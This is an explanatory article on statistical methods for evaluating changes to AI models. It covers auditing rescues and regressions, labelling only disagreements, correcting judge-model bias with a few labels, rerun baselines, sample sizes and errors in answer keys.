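The sample of changes has to be random, because picking the most striking ones would bias the result. It is also safer if the expert does not know which answer came from the perturbed model.

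*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) uses the same idea to compare an old and a new network for screening heart recordings. The networks disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those.

Labelling only the cases where two versions disagree shows how much their performance differs, but not how well either performs. To estimate the new network's performance, Musgrove and colleagues had to add this difference to the old network's performance from an earlier study. The old network dismissed 72.7% of false alarms in that study but 81.4% on a separate, fully labelled set of recordings, so an old baseline can be a poor guide to current performance.

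### When unchanged answers matter

Unchanged answers cancel out in a comparison of accuracy over all questions, but they may not if the system can abstain, as NoisyCoconut can. Suppose two versions give identical answers to 1,000 questions, but each returns only the 500 it is most confident about. If they return different halves, one version could be right on 90% of the questions it answers and the other on 50%.

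If both versions answer the same number of questions, comparing their accuracy requires labels only for the changed answers and the questions that only one version answers. If the numbers differ, the unchanged answers need labels too, because the two accuracies have different denominators.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) tested this in 108 comparisons of classifiers on nine datasets. Labels for the items on which the classifiers disagreed settled every comparison of accuracy, but none of the comparisons on a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Determining the winner on that measure took labels for 56% to 57% of the items on average, even when the most useful items were chosen with hindsight.

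The same problem affects F1, a score for detection tasks that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, and an expert labels those three. Depending on which of the other seven items are positive, the first classifier scores 0.20 and the second 0, or the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.86, so either could be better.

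A few extra labels are often enough to show which classifier is best. In 3,200 comparisons on sets of 500 items, the classifiers disagreed on 54.5 items on average. Finding the classifier with the best F1 took an average of 121 labels, including those for the disagreements. Accepting a choice that could be at most 0.01 worse reduced this to 75.

### Adding cheap judgements to a few labels

A judge model can compare all the changed answers cheaply, and a few labels can then measure its bias. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a small number of true labels:

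estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (truth − judge) over labelled items

Suppose the judge picks the new answer for 91 of the 120 changes and the old one for 29. This suggests a net gain of 62 right answers, or 6.2 points. An expert then labels a random sample of 40 changes. On those 40, the judge's scores add up to +20 and the true scores to +14, so the judge overstates the gain by 0.15 per change, or 18 in total. The corrected estimate is 44 right answers, or 4.4 points.

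The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever its size, as long as the labelled items are a random sample. But if the difference between the label and the judge's score varies more from item to item than the label does, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. Later versions multiply the judge's scores by a weight that falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

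Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, extend this to several signals at once. They use a judge's scores, comparisons with other models' answers, the model's stated confidence, and how much the judge's scores vary with the wording of its prompt. With one signal, their estimator is

estimate = labelled accuracy − β × (signal's average on labelled items − signal's average on all items)

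The adjustment corrects for an unrepresentative labelled set. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the labelled questions, but the judge's average score is 0.70 on those and 0.66 on all questions. The labelled questions were then probably a little easier than the rest, and with β = 0.8 the estimate falls to 56.8%. If the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because both averages rise equally.

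The researchers tested the method on three models and eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 labels. They estimated how accuracy varied with features such as question difficulty or length. On average, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.5 compared with using labels alone, while the best competing method reduced it by a factor of 2.6.

They also derive a version for the gap between two systems, which is what someone testing an intervention needs. It scores each question +1 for a rescue, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. They did not test this version on data.

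### How much a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers it scores. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.33 labels, and with 0.9 it is 5.3. The limit applies to any unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy that uses only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how they depend on the question.

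The researchers also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, so such a judge can save at most half the labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This fits the better results of Zhang and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge much weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.

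This limit may well apply to a model that judges its own answers. In the LatentSeek experiments, the largest model's judgments of its own attempts were correct slightly less often than its ordinary solutions were.

Lee and colleagues likewise worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone on the same labelling budget. None of the judges they measured on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between models' answers, had yet met those conditions.

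Auditing only the changed answers can reduce the number of labels needed much further, without a judge. In the helpful case, 60 labels from the changed answers give as precise an estimate as about 560 from all questions. The reduction shrinks as an intervention changes more answers, so it is largest for an intervention with a good gate.

### Overriding a majority vote

Ma and Zhang counted rescues and regressions separately, which few studies do. They did not perturb hidden states, but they also asked whether replacing an answer helps. They gave 150 competition maths questions to three open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, and took a majority vote over 16 responses. They then collected eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one.

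The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from a second model acting as a helper. The table gives averages over models, with changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Source of new answers | Votes changed, 5 of 8 must agree | Change in accuracy | Votes changed, all 8 must agree | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
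| Same model | 1.0% | +0.74 | 0% | 0 |
| Programs | 5.0% | +2.15 | 1.8% | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | 11.3% | +8.59 | 1.0% | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | 4.7% | −1.19 | 0.5% | +0.52 |

When five answers had to agree, programs and less accurate helpers changed almost the same share of votes, but average accuracy rose with programs and fell with the helpers. The fall could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. Even so, the share of votes changed did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

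Per 100 votes, the programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions when five had to agree. When six had to agree, they made 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Net accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement in reliability.

Requiring more agreement did not always make the changes more reliable. With a more accurate helper, 84% of the changes were rescues when seven of the eight answers had to agree, compared with 54% when all eight had to. The unanimous changes came from five questions, so this drop is weak evidence against requiring unanimity.

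Combining the model with a better helper also brings no gain over using the helper alone. Qwen3-30B's answers raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by 14 points when five of them had to agree. But a simple vote among Qwen3-30B's eight answers was 0.4 points more accurate than the combination, without needing the weaker model's 16 responses.

### Rescues without an intervention

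Language models usually sample their answers at random, so running one again can fix a mistake. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly, and it gets 300 of 1,000 questions right. If an experimenter reruns only the 700 failures with an intervention that does nothing, the model will get about 210 of them right, and the intervention will seem to have fixed 30% of the failures.

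Rerunning the 300 right answers too would make about 210 of them wrong. These regressions would cancel out the rescues, leaving accuracy at 30%. If the experimenter reruns only the failures, the model gets a second chance only on questions where a new answer can't lower its accuracy.

The rescue rate expected from chance can be lower than the model's accuracy. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and no chance on another 500, so its average accuracy is again 30%. On average, it fails 200 of the first group and all 500 of the second. Rerunning those 700 failures rescues 120, or 17%. Only an unperturbed rerun of the same failures shows the rescue rate an intervention has to beat. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they continued wrong proposals with and without steering.

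For a deterministic recursive reasoner, the matching comparison is to continue the failed run without a perturbation.

### Other comparisons to make

A perturbed method often uses more computation than the plain model, so the plain model should get the same amount when the two are compared. A recursive reasoner can run for the same number of update steps, and a language model can draw extra samples and vote, matching all the computation the perturbed method used, including scoring, gradients and failed attempts. On Sudoku-Extreme, most of the gain from Probabilistic TRM disappeared in such a comparison.

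An experimenter can test whether a steering direction matters by replacing it with several random directions of the same length, applied at the same layer and tokens. If these help as much, the benefit comes from disturbing the model or from retrying, not from the chosen direction. The lengths have to match, which they did not in GradCuit's test.

The best control changes only the factor being tested. In another test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran each program or asked the model to predict its output. Running the programs changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while using the predicted outputs changed no votes. This is good evidence that running the programs mattered, although the 15 votes came from only five questions.

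Trying many settings and reporting the best one also produces false gains. Researchers run this risk when they tune the noise scale on the same labels they use to report results. Suppose they try seven noise scales, each of which on average corrects 4.5% of answers and makes another 4.5% wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged. On 100 questions, each result varies by about 3 points by chance. If the seven results are independent, the best will show a gain of about 4 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on other questions and fixing it before the test.

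Ma and Zhang disclose that they explored some of their agreement levels after seeing test results. In their main analysis, they report all four levels instead of picking the best.

### Enough questions and runs

A gain measured on a few questions can disappear in a larger test. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026) tested whether notes from earlier problems help a language model answer graduate-level science questions. On 40 questions, one way of storing the notes raised accuracy by 15 points, but the 95% interval was −2.5 to +32.5 points. They had planned a larger test before reporting any gain, and the gain on its 98 questions was 1 point.

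McNemar's test is a standard check on paired results like these. It calculates how often fair coin flips would split the rescues and regressions at least as unevenly as they did. A split of 70 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. With a tenth of the questions, the same rates give 7 rescues and 2 regressions, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* uses the test to compare two systems for finding delays in care. One system was right on 34 cases that the other missed, and there were no cases of the reverse.

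Smaller effects take many more questions to detect. If rescues and regressions together make up 9% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires about 270 questions, while the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain requires about 1,750. With 30 questions, the number in SPREAD's smallest test, the margin of error for the 5-point gain would be about ±11 points.

Repeating a test with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on sampling luck, but it does not replace testing new questions. Fifty runs on each of 20 questions still cover only 20 questions. In one of Ma and Zhang's additional tests, all 13 changed votes were rescues, but the test ran each question four times, so some of the 13 may come from the same question. For their main results, they group all outcomes for a question when computing margins of error.

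Linked questions cause a similar problem. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems and ran each problem once per condition. The open model GLM 5.3 solved 21 with web access and 26 without. The gap came largely from a single sign error that spread through a set of linked problems, so it is weak evidence that web access hurts.

### Errors in the answer key

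Reference answers can be wrong too. The best agent in Chandra and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who wrote those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that GPT-6 Astra's answers were right.

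Such errors are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. These flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases that the experts examined.

An error in the answer key can make a regression count as a rescue, or a rescue count as a regression. If an intervention moves the model from the true answer to the key's wrong one, the experimenter records a rescue. This matters most for accurate models. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the key is wrong for 30 of those. The experimenter counts 80 failures, of which 30 are correct answers. An intervention that targets the recorded failures could change those 30 to wrong answers, and the experimenter would not count the changes as regressions.

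An expert who rechecks the changed answers will catch these cases without reviewing the whole key. The expert should check recorded rescues as well as recorded regressions, because correcting the regressions alone could make the intervention look better but never worse.
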